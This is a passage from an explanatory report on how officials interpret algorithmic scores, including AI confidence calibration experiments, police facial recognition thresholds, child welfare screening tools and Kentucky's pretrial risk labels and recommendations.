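Another group saw numbers similar to the stretched ones, but the experimenters had drawn the outcomes at random. This group's ratings tracked the numbers significantly less, and its members reported the least trust of any group. They saw the outcome after every prediction and had evidently noticed that the numbers were unrelated to the outcomes.

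### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A badly calibrated percentage can still be useful if right answers generally get higher figures than wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this property *metacognitive sensitivity*. They measure it with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 when the scores carry no information about which answers are right, and 1 when every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

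In one experiment, 110 people watched three-second animations of colored dots and said which of four colors was the most common. In each of 100 trials, participants gave an answer, saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer before seeing the correct one. Each participant worked with one of five assistants, in groups of 21 to 23.

| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUC | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
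|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

Participants whose assistant gave uninformative confidence scores did about as well as the assistant alone, so they could have done as well by copying it. Those who saw very informative scores did much better than either the person or the assistant alone. The assistant in the last row was right only 55 percent of the time, yet it helped people more than three others that were right 66 percent of the time. The groups were small, so the figures are rough, but the differences between this assistant and those three were statistically significant. A buyer who compares two systems only on accuracy could easily pick the one that helps staff less.

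The paper also works out what an ideal reader would do. She should keep her own answer while the displayed confidence is below a switch point, *c**, and take the AI's answer above it. With logit(*x*) as the log-odds, ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)), the switch point is:

logit(*c**) = σ² × [ logit(*h*) − logit(θ) ] / (μ₁ − μ₀) + (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2

Here *h* is the chance that the reader's own answer is right, and θ is the AI's overall accuracy. The AI's confidence, in log-odds, averages μ₁ on its right answers and μ₀ on its wrong ones, with a spread of σ around each average. If the AI is right 66 percent of the time, with μ₁ = 1, μ₀ = −1 and σ = 1, a reader who would be right 55 percent of the time should switch to the AI's answer once its confidence reaches 44 percent, while one who would be right 90 percent of the time should wait until it reaches 68 percent.

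Two careful people looking at the same screen should therefore use different thresholds for following the system, and each should adjust their threshold from case to case as their own evidence gets better or worse. If everyone in an office followed the system above 60, experts would sometimes defer at scores that are too low, and novices would sometimes rely on their own judgment when they should defer.

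### Learning what "90%" is worth

Unlike the ideal reader, real readers have to learn how the AI's confidence relates to its accuracy. The 2026 experiment by Li and Steyvers tested how well people do this. On each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched colored dots for one second, saw the AI's answer with its confidence rounded to the nearest ten percent, and judged whether the AI was right. They immediately learned whether their judgment was correct, and earned one cent if it was.

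The dot task was a cover story. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do better than chance only by learning what the percentages meant. All four versions of the AI were right exactly half the time and differed only in how their confidence related to their accuracy.

| Version of the AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Best line between accepting and rejecting | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
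|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 50%, accepting below it | 42% | 69% |

People coped well with an AI that was overconfident or underconfident. The group with the overconfident AI accepted 62 percent of its wrong answers at first and 19 percent by the end. People had a much harder time when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44 percent of participants still had an accuracy of 60 percent or less over the last 20 trials, compared with under 15 percent in each of the other groups.

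Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If the screen shows confidence *c*, the participant believes that the AI is right with probability *v*, where:

logit(*v*) = *b* + *w* × logit(*c*)

The number *b* is the participant's baseline trust, and *w* is how strongly he responds to the displayed confidence. After each trial he compares what he believed, *v*, with what happened, *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is δ = *g* − *v*. He adds a fraction of δ to *b* and a fraction of δ × logit(*c*) to *w*. Those fractions are his learning rates, and they can differ for right and wrong answers.

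On average, participants began with *b* at 0.60 and *w* at 0.69. They took a displayed 90 percent to mean that the AI was right about 89 percent of the time, and a displayed 50 percent to mean about 65. Suppose the overconfident AI shows such a person 90 percent and is wrong. With that group's learning rates, *b* falls to about 0.19 and *w* to about 0.59, and the person takes the next displayed 90 percent to mean about 82, seven points lower than before the mistake.

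The same averages give a rough idea of participants' cutoffs. People in the overconfident group started out accepting answers with confidence above 20 to 30 percent. After 50 trials they accepted only answers above about 66 percent, which was still below the best cutoff of 75 percent. The whole session took about nine minutes and nobody had given them a rule, so their cutoff was a small-scale example of an informal threshold. It has to be inferred from a fitted model because the participants never stated it.

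Those who failed with the reversed AI ended up with a *w* of almost exactly zero, meaning they had stopped paying attention to the misleading percentages. A negative *w* would have let them use the percentages by reading them in reverse. The participants who did learn had changed *w* about 30 times as fast after the AI's wrong answers. People seem ready to believe that a score is too high or useless, but many need a good deal of persuading that it runs backward.

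### Offices without an answer key

Volunteers in these experiments found out the right answer within seconds, dozens of times in a row. A judge who releases a defendant may wait months to find out whether he comes to court, and she never finds out what a detained defendant would have done. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when people find out the right answer late or never.

Feedback in an office also depends on the decision, so an informal threshold for which cases to pursue cuts off the direct evidence that it is too high. Suppose an immigration officer skips every address with a score below 60. If addresses in the 50s were correct three times out of four, he would have no direct way of noticing, because he never visits them. He could still find out that scores in the 60s are worse than they look and raise his line to 70, but he would have only indirect grounds for lowering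 it.

In other ways, officials are better placed than the participants in these experiments. Participants in *Learning to Trust* had only the percentage to go on and a cent at stake, while a judge has a file, two lawyers and the defendant in front of her, and more at stake. The experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to how people read a number they can't check against anything else, but a weaker guide to what happens when an official has good information of her own and time to look at it.

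### Face matches that officers took as settled

Police facial recognition scores can be misread. In England and Wales, officers use retrospective facial recognition to compare images from sources such as security cameras and social media with stored custody photographs. The software turns each face into a numerical template and compares the templates, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The resulting similarity score is not the probability that two images show the same person, so investigators should corroborate a match before they act on it.

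In 2026, HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, published an inspection of police use of facial recognition. Its press release, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, reports that some less experienced investigators did not always understand the need for further enquiries. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the report as finding that some investigators didn't know results were "intelligence rather than evidence". Inspectors also found a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on the technology, "which led to inappropriate investigative action".

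The campaign group Big Brother Watch puts the finding more strongly in its summary, saying that some officers had been treating "facial recognition probability scoring as entirely accurate". That wording is the group's own, and it changes the finding somewhat. The inspectorate describes a mistake about the status of a match, which an investigator could make without looking at the score. The press release gives no figure above which officers stopped checking. The inspection is good evidence that some officers were too certain, but it doesn't document an informal threshold.

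A Home Office survey published with the inspection suggests that the confusion is fairly common. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that about a third of the officers surveyed were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification, which it does not. Nearly two-thirds couldn't remember any training on facial recognition in the past year. The 779 Police National Database users who responded were 13 percent of those eligible, and they may differ from those who didn't respond.

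The true picture among investigators could well be worse. Existing training is mostly for the database's operators, and the investigators who request searches may never have had any. According to the inspectorate, the less experienced investigators request searches more often, and they also understand the results least.

Police forces also have little chance to learn from their mistakes. They request more than 300,000 searches a year, but Biometric Update reports that they often lacked the information to judge how effectively they were using them. National rules require each force to audit 1 percent of its records. LBC reports that two forces had audited the correct number and ten had audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who couldn't get into the database, and 22 sent in an incomplete return or none at all. An investigator whose match turns out to be the wrong person will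 presumably hear about it, but colleagues may not, in which case they will go on reading their own matches as before.

A match shown as "100 percent" is the hardest to read correctly, because a police officer who takes the figure for a probability will think the match is certain. On a similarity scale, 100 may mean only that two images reached the top of the algorithm's range, or that the software rounded up from 99.6. Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger in 2023 after a casino's facial recognition system reported a "100 percent" match between him and a man the casino had banned.

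Suppose an officer reads a score of "85 percent" as an 85 percent chance that he has the right man, which is already a mistake. The man then produces a driver's license in another name. Assume that 95 percent of innocent people could do this, but only 5 percent of wanted men, who would need a good forgery. The odds of 85 to 15 shrink by a factor of 19, and the chance that the man is the wanted one falls to about 23 percent. If the officer had started from 100 percent, neither the license nor any other evidence could have lowered it, and he would have had to conclude that the license was fake.

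### When the displayed score was wrong

Officials don't always follow the score. The best evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20 for each report. It estimates two risks for every child involved, that authorities will remove the child from home and that someone will report the child again, and displays the highest result. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool marks the report as a "mandatory screen-in". This threshold is official, but staff can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

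After the launch, the county discovered that some of the system's inputs were wrong because live database queries had returned zeros instead of a family's history. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores staff should have seen and compared them with what staff did. Their data cover 11,802 reports and exclude those the county was legally required to investigate.

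Staff took some account of the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after its introduction, but they chose different reports. Among reports whose correct score called for a mandatory screen-in, the investigation rate rose from 58 to 71 percent.

Staff did not always follow the tool. They investigated 66 percent of the reports it marked as mandatory, and 57 percent of those it marked by mistake. The first figure includes the mistakes, so the rate for correctly marked reports must have been higher than 66 percent. Staff made these distinctions without knowing that the tool was faulty, even though they had to go to a supervisor each time they overrode it.

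Staff were even better at catching scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score from 11 to 15 but the correct score was higher, they investigated almost 60 percent of reports, compared with about 30 percent of other reports with the same displayed scores. Their suspicion seems to have been justified. Among the families they investigated, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low and 15 percent of the others.

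When a family's score was too high, staff investigated about as often as when the score was right, except at the very top of the scale. They protected many children whose displayed risk was too low, but did much less for families whose displayed risk was too high.

Among reports that should have had the mandatory mark, staff investigated about the same share whatever score the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score made no difference to these reports, it is unclear why their investigation rate jumped when the tool arrived. The tool may have led staff to read the records more carefully in general, or the fault may have happened to affect families whose danger was obvious from the phone call. The study used existing records and could not vary one factor at a time, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

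De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that staff could still open the records behind the score, where the family's history was correct. Staff had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to judge a report without it. The study can't show whether people hired later would do as well, because its data end in 2017.

Whether a screener could notice a wrong score also depended on the kind of error. If she saw a low score and then opened a long history of earlier reports, she could see that the two disagreed. She would have no such warning if the history itself were wrong, or if the model gave too much weight to something accurately recorded. An immigration officer working from an outdated address has the same problem, because the record he can check is the one that produced the score.

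## How decision-makers compare scores across cases

A child welfare worker may screen a report about a bruise in the morning, with a score of 12, and one about a house without heating after lunch, with a score of 17. She can easily see that the second score is five points higher, but without the scores she would hardly ask how much worse one case was than the other.

Sociologists call this conversion of unlike things into amounts on one scale *commensuration*. Espeland and Stevens defined it in 1998 as "the comparison of different entities according to a common metric", a definition quoted in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026). According to the foreword *What Numbers Do*, numbers turn differences of kind into differences of degree, though phone numbers and street addresses are exceptions. An ELITE dossier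 contains both sorts of number. Officers don't rank houses by street number, but they may well prefer an address with a confidence score of 90 to one with a score of 40.

Agencies often want decision-makers to compare scores across cases. A court with 60 defendants and 20 places on a supervision program has to choose among them, and a common scale helps it treat similar people alike. But the scale leaves out the reasons for each score, which can be very different for two people with the same score.

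### Dictionaries, CD players and an exam score

People often can't tell whether an unfamiliar number is good or bad until they see another one beside it. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. According to the website Read the Sequences, students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the smaller one and $20 for the larger, while those who saw both offered $19 for the smaller and $27 for the larger.

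Hsee's explanation is that few students know how many entries a music dictionary should have, so 20,000 meant little to someone who saw it alone, whereas anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. Students who saw both dictionaries could see that one had twice as many entries, and they gave the number more weight. If the same happens in an office, an official will give an unfamiliar score little weight in the first case she sees and more once she can compare it with other cases.

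Telling people the usual range of a score can have the same effect as showing them a second case. Hsee asked another 202 students about two CD players, one with less distortion (0.003 percent against 0.01) and the other with room for more discs (20 against 5). Students who judged one player alone offered $212 for the one with less distortion and $256 for the one that held more discs. When he told others that distortion usually runs from 0.002 to 0.012 percent, they offered $222 for the one with less distortion and $177 for the one that held more discs.

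A later experiment used something closer to a displayed score. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) had 294 students each rate one imaginary university applicant from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). The applicant had taken an exam unfamiliar to the students, and different students saw different scores.

| What the students knew about the exam | Rating at 1,100 | Rating at 1,200 | Rating at 1,300 | Rating at 1,400 |
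|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher was better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Students who knew only the average, 1,250, treated it almost as a pass mark, though nobody had told them it was a cutoff. Their ratings barely differed between 1,100 and 1,200, jumped by 1.7 points between 1,200 and 1,300, and then rose only a little. A judge who hears in training that the average defendant scores 5 may similarly see a 4 as good and a 6 as bad but hardly distinguish a 6 from an 8. However, the students were rating an invented person with nothing at stake, so the experiment shows how a threshold could form, not that one has formed in any court.

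Most officials fall between Hsee's two conditions. They decide cases one at a time but remember earlier ones, and Hsee and colleagues note that such memories bring some comparison into a separate judgment. Two judges using the same software could therefore interpret a score of 6 differently if one had just handled several cases scored 9.

### Douglas County's scores from 1 to 20

The most direct record of officials discussing scores comes from Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of child welfare workers meet to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county filmed 52 of these meetings during a trial of a new scoring tool, in which randomly chosen teams could see the tool's scores and the others could not. Eiermann and colleagues had 41 usable recordings, whose transcripts cover 207 reports. They don't say how many of those reports had a score on screen.

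The tool scores each child from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Its developers fitted it to child welfare and public benefits records from the rest of the Denver area, using 460 inputs. It uses nothing from the new report. The chance of removal was less than 5 percent for children who scored below 9 and 35 percent for those who scored 20. The screen showed the score on a dial, next to a chart of the predicted removal rate at every score.

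A team would go through the family's history, read the new report, discuss it and reach a first view before looking up the score. The average report took about 12 minutes. Staff had received three hours of training, but some admitted they hadn't read the materials or didn't know what the scores meant. In discussions, staff mentioned only the score and ignored the percentage beside it.

Some teams made a game of guessing the score in advance. One worker guessed 8 and a colleague guessed 15. After they briefly discussed the family's history, which was "not too bad", the first worker decided to "stick with 8". Staff generally expected a long history to produce a high score. They also expected parents' criminal records to raise it, although the tool didn't use criminal records.

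Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores and set aside the middle. One team couldn't decide about a complicated report, looked up the score, found an 8 and took it as favoring neither decision. A worker on another team called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", which is fair as a remark about rank, since a 12 is near the middle of the scale. But an 8 stood for a chance of removal below 5 percent, much closer to the risk at the bottom of the scale than to the 35 percent at the top, and the chart beside the score showed this fairly low risk.

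When a score agreed with the team's first view, staff moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question such a score. When a score disagreed, staff usually found a reason to discount it, saying that the tool gave too much weight to old events or a parent's drinking, or that it lacked information about help a family was already getting. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns were "from the past" and the agency had already looked into them. Some of these objections were sound, because the tool did not take the new allegation into account. But a worker who questions only the scores she disagrees with will rarely learn that her first view was wrong.

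Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether reports with higher scores were more likely to lead to an investigation. They found no significant relationship: the coefficient was −0.02 per point of score, with a standard error of 0.04 and a *p*-value of 0.72. This does not rule out a moderate relationship, because the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.06. At the upper end, a report with a score of 20 would have three times the odds of investigation of a report with a score of 1. The test also assumes the same slope across the whole scale, so it could easily miss a jump at 18 or 19 that affected only a few reports.

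The flat result is surprising because staff who never saw a score would still have investigated more of the high-scoring families if their judgments and the scores had reflected the same dangers. The two were probably based on different information, since the tool used only past records and the staff gave much of their attention to the new report.

In the transcripts, two decisions changed because of a high score, both toward doing more. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16 it reconsidered some cuts that might or might not have come from scratching. In the other, a team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a worker said "I don't feel comfortable", and the team alerted the colleagues handling that case. Eiermann and colleagues report a similar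 pattern in the wider trial, where staff who saw scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones.

Eiermann and colleagues did not observe teams in the transcripts reasoning that they should investigate every report above a certain removal risk. This is evidence against the idea that a displayed score naturally becomes an informal threshold, because staff were shown the score, were told to take it into account, and faced many ambiguous cases in which a simple rule would have saved time. The county's procedure may have kept them from adopting a threshold, because it required them to reach a view together before looking at the score.

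Other parts of the study suggest how a threshold might develop. Staff treated low scores on the 20-level risk scale as reassurance, ignored middle scores, and occasionally reopened a decision because of a high score. If a team came to agree on where "high" began, it would have a threshold. The recordings come from the tool's early days, when staff had little experience with it, and the workers knew researchers were filming them. Both the tool and the meetings have changed since, so the findings may not describe the county today.

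### Whether 47 is more than 42

Staff in Douglas County mostly compared a score with their own opinion. Officials who have to choose between two people compare one score with another, and the result depends on the errors in both. Suppose a supervision program has one place left, and the court wants to give it to whichever of two defendants is more likely to miss court. Their displayed risks are 42 and 47 percent, and each estimate has a standard error of 5 points. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two scores, σ₁ and σ₂ their standard errors, and ρ the correlation between their errors, the probability that the second defendant really has the higher risk is:

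Φ( (*s*₂ − *s*₁) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) )

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. With independent errors, ρ is zero and the standard error of the gap is √50, or about 7.1 points. The 5-point gap is 0.71 standard errors, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76, so the court would correctly identify the higher-risk defendant in roughly three out of four such pairs. To be right in 95 percent of them, it would need a gap of about 12 points.

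Correlated errors can change the answer a good deal.

| Correlation between the errors | Standard error of the gap | Chance that the 47 marks the higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 8.7 points | 72% |
| 0 | 7.1 points | 76% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 points | 84% |
| 0.9 | 2.2 points | 99% |

The errors in two people's scores are positively correlated when one fault affects both scores in the same way. If the model was developed in a city where more defendants miss court, both scores may be several points too high but still in the right order. A fault can also push the scores in opposite directions. A model that exaggerates the effect of age could score a 19-year-old too high and a 50-year-old too low.

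The formula also assumes normal errors and a *flat prior*, meaning that before seeing the scores the court had no reason to think some risks more likely than others. The court usually knows something about how risk varies among the defendants it sees. If their true risks are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, part of any gap between two scores is probably error, and the 76 percent falls to 69 percent.

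Even if the court knew for certain which defendant had the higher risk, it would still know little about these two people. Suppose that their risks of missing court were exactly 42 and 47 percent and that they behaved independently. Among pairs like this in which just one person misses court, the higher-risk person would be the one who misses only 55 percent of the time.

### The same 0.8 for different faces

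The calculation above assumes that both scores mean the same thing. Similarity scores from facial recognition can mean different things when the faces belong to different groups. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, which British police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets, to search about 180,000 images.

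With no minimum score, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for someone in the collection. The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people not in the collection, where any face returned would be wrong. The table below gives the share of those searches that returned at least one wrong face at each minimum score. The last column gives the share of searches for people in the collection that found the right person.

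| Minimum score | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men | Right person found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 99.8% |

About a tenth of the searches for Black women who were not in the collection returned a wrong face. POST describes Black women as the subject of "the highest percentage (9.9%) of false positive identifications", which a reader could mistake for their share of all wrong matches.

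If only one in ten of the people police search for is in the collection, 1,000 searches for Black women at a minimum score of 0.80 would find the right woman about 99 times and return only wrong faces about 89 times. When the software returned someone, the woman in the photograph would be in the collection about 53 percent of the time. For white women, with a wrong-face rate of 0.1 percent, the figure would be 99 percent. An investigator who gave equal weight to results above 0.80 in both kinds of case would be seriously mistaken, and the mistake would most likely harm a stranger in the database who looks somewhat like the woman in the photograph.

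Some of the differences between groups are uncertain. At 0.80, the rate is 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people, with standard errors of 1.1 and 1.5 points. By the formula for two scores, there is about a 79 percent chance that the true rate is higher for Black people, and the laboratory classes the difference as not significant. The gap between both of these groups and white people is far too large to be explained by this uncertainty.

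A higher minimum score removes the wrong faces but creates a different inequality. At a minimum of 0.90, the software found 98 percent of the Asian people in the test collection, 91 percent of the white people and 87 percent of the Black people. Police chose a higher setting for the national database and then reversed the decision. That database is about a hundred times larger than the test collection, so more wrong faces would probably pass at the same minimum.

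The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that the government has bought a new algorithm with settings at which performance doesn't vary significantly between groups. It also says that a trained operator and an investigating officer look at every potential match, and that police never act on the algorithm's result alone. These checks should catch many wrong faces, but they depend on people comparing photographs, and a wrong face that scores above the minimum is likely to resemble the right one.

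### 0.64 in London and 55 in Essex

Live facial recognition software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers when a similarity score reaches an official threshold. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the Metropolitan Police in London and South Wales Police use a threshold of 0.64, while Essex Police has used 55. Soon after describing Essex, the article includes a question about the effect of "using a lower similarity threshold". A reader could easily read 55 as 0.55 and conclude that Essex was stopping people on weaker matches.

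That conclusion doesn't follow, because the forces use different products. London and South Wales use NEC's NeoFace, and Essex uses Corsight's software. On NEC's scale, 0.55 would be worrying. According to ID Tech Wire, the National Physical Laboratory found no false matches at 0.64 and one at 0.62, but at 0.58 and below Black people were significantly more likely than others to be falsely matched. The laboratory also tested Corsight's software, and Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that differences between groups were not significant at either 55 or 63. Essex has had doubts about bias, though not because 55 is smaller than 64. It commissioned two studies, which disagreed, and paused its use of the system to work on updates with Corsight.

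Facial recognition scores have no standard scale. POST states that thresholds are values between 0 and 1, which fits NEC's product but not Corsight's. In one test by the US standards agency NIST, an algorithm with a threshold of 2.987 wrongly matched white men in 30 percent of searches. Raising the threshold by about 12 percent, to 3.358, cut that rate by a factor of a thousand, to 0.03 percent.

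The same score can mean very different things in two products, even when both use a scale from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.64, NEC's software produced no false positives, while at 0.70 Cognitec's returned a wrong face in a third of searches for people who were not in the collection. Part of this difference arises because Cognitec's software was tested on a much larger collection. The laboratory warns in any case that thresholds for different algorithms are "not directly comparable".

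A police force choosing between two products can compare their error rates even though their scores aren't comparable. It could run both on the same photographs and watchlist, set each so that it wrongly flags one passer-by in 10,000, and count how many wanted people each finds. The laboratory tested NEC's and Corsight's software with the same method and images, so most of the necessary data should exist.

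POST also calls 0.6 an "accuracy threshold", which could be misread to mean that the software is right 60 percent of the time. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, or 99.5 percent.

### A fixed line on a moving scale

A score from last year may not mean the same as an equal score today, because developers replace their models and a new model can give the same case a different score. If an update to Cognitec's software raised every similarity score by 0.05 and changed nothing else, an investigator who kept ignoring everything below 0.80 would be accepting matches that used to score 0.75 or more. By the laboratory's figures, wrong faces would then turn up in 13.1 percent of searches for people who aren't in the database, up from 2.7 percent. If the update lowered every score by 0.05 instead, the rate would fall to 0.2 percent, but searches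 would also miss more of the people who are in the database.

Real updates move some scores up and others down. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* explains that Cognitec has released newer algorithms since the version the laboratory tested. The table above therefore doesn't show what a score of 0.80 means in the newer ones. The same problem arises outside policing. A website might use Perspective API, a Google service that rates how toxic a comment is, to hide comments above a fixed score. It would have to check that cut-off whenever the model changed. A researcher who counts automated accounts with Botometer, which rates how much a social media account behaves like a bot, would have to do the same.

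The same threshold can produce more false matches as a watchlist grows, even if the software stays the same. Computer Weekly reports that the laboratory found NeoFace, at one setting, would wrongly match one person in 60,000 against a watchlist of 1,000 faces and one in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000. A force that gradually expanded its list from 1,000 to 10,000 faces could therefore get ten times as many false alerts without changing the setting.

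An agency can correct for an update by running a set of old cases through both versions and finding the new score that gives the same error rates as the old threshold. Somebody is usually responsible for doing this when the threshold is official. An informal threshold is harder to correct because it appears in no policy or setting. A caseworker who has learned to worry at a score of 16 may not know that the tool has changed, and whoever changed it has no way of knowing that she uses that threshold.

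## How labels and recommendations turn a scale into a line

A caseworker who starts to worry at a score of 16 has drawn her own line. In many agencies, somebody else has already drawn lines by dividing the scale into *score bands*, ranges of scores that share a label, such as "high risk", or a color. The label may be meant only as a summary, but officials can treat people just above a boundary differently from people just below it. The best evidence comes from courts, where researchers have compared defendants with nearly the same scores.

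### One point apart

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how Kentucky scored people after an arrest. From March 2011 to June 2013, pretrial officers, who were court staff, used twelve yes-or-no questions to give each person a score from 0 to 24. They then converted the score into a level, which was low for 0 to 5, moderate for 6 to 13, and high for 14 to 24. Within a day of the arrest, an officer phoned a judge and reported the level but not the score, and the judge set bail in a few minutes.

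Here are three invented defendants, scored with Kentucky's points.

| | Carl | Dana | Evan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verified local address | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier misdemeanor convictions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| New charge while another case is pending | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| No verified means of support | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 13 | 14 |
| What the judge hears | moderate | moderate | high |

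The judge hears the same word for Carl and Dana, who are seven points apart, but different words for Dana and Evan, who are one point apart. Dana and Evan differ only in that nobody verified that Evan had a job or someone to support him. Chance could matter as much. Officers counted a local address as verified only if at least five people, reached through the defendant's phone, confirmed it, so a defendant with 12 points would have 14 if the fifth person didn't pick up.

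The state had also just changed the points and the boundaries. Until March 18, 2011, high risk began at 13, a pending case added only 5 points, and several other answers had different values. Evan would have scored 10 or 11 under the old table, so if the police had arrested him a week before the change, a judge would have heard "moderate".

Labels can produce a jump in decisions even if the judge reasons correctly. Suppose the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest rises by 2 percentage points with each point of score, from 14 percent at a score of 6 to 50 percent at 24. Dana's risk is then 28 percent and Evan's is 30 percent. If defendants are spread evenly over the scale, the average risk is 21 percent in the moderate band and 40 percent in the high band. A judge who knows these averages but hears only the labels will reasonably estimate Dana's risk at 21 percent and Evan's at 40 percent,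 a gap of 19 percentage points instead of the actual 2.

### Kentucky adds a recommendation

Before June 2011, Kentucky's pretrial officers could mention the risk level to judges on the phone, but no policy told them what to do about it. On June 8, a new state law, House Bill 463, began advising judges to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls "lenient bail". It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the advice by giving the officer a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

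Because the risk calculation stayed the same, Kentucky offers a rare chance to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the underlying prediction. Where to put the line was a policy choice. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been lenient in only 32 percent of all cases. Albright calculates that to keep that rate, legislators would have had to recommend leniency for scores below 4 rather than below 14.

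She measured the effect in two ways, using about 131,000 bail decisions. She excluded the many misdemeanors for which House Bill 463 also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests. One method, *difference-in-differences*, compares the change over time among defendants who gained a recommendation with the change among those who didn't. Judges had been lenient in 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk cases. After the law took effect, that figure rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, an increase of about half. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13. Judges still required money in roughly half of the cases where the law advised against it.

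The other method concentrates on defendants close to the line between moderate and high. Judges never heard the point totals, but Albright could reconstruct them from the recorded answers. After the law took effect, defendants just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. The recommendation explains only part of this gap. The label changed at the same place, and so did defendants' records: the share with an earlier felony conviction rose from around 40 to around 60 percent. Both of those differences had existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. She therefore subtracted:

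After the law: recommendation + label + felony records = 12.7 points

Before the law: label + felony records = 6.5 points

Recommendation alone = 12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 points

Judges gave lenient bail to 16 percent of defendants with a score of 14, so a rise of 6.2 percentage points is a relative increase of about 40 percent.

### What judges did with the label alone

The subtraction is valid only if judges used the risk level as much before the law as after it. But the law also required pretrial officers to report the level on every call, which had previously been optional. If some judges had been deciding without it, part of the 6.2 points would come from those judges hearing the level for the first time.

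To estimate how often judges had used the level, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate, which falls between 5 and 6 points. The recommendation was the same on both sides of this boundary, since neither group had one before June 2011 and both had the same one afterward. Defendants just below the boundary were still more likely to get lenient bail, by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it. If 9.9 percentage points is the full effect of hearing "low" instead of "moderate", judges must have been using the levels in about 7.9/9.9, or 80 percent, of cases before anyone required them to.

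This lets her put bounds on the effect of the recommendation. If the label was in use in 80 percent of earlier cases, the 6.5-point gap at the high-risk line equals 80 percent of the full label effect plus the effect of felony records, so the full label effect is at most 8.1 points there. Up to a fifth of that effect, or 1.6 points, could be part of the 6.2 points. The recommendation therefore accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase in lenient decisions of 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the line.

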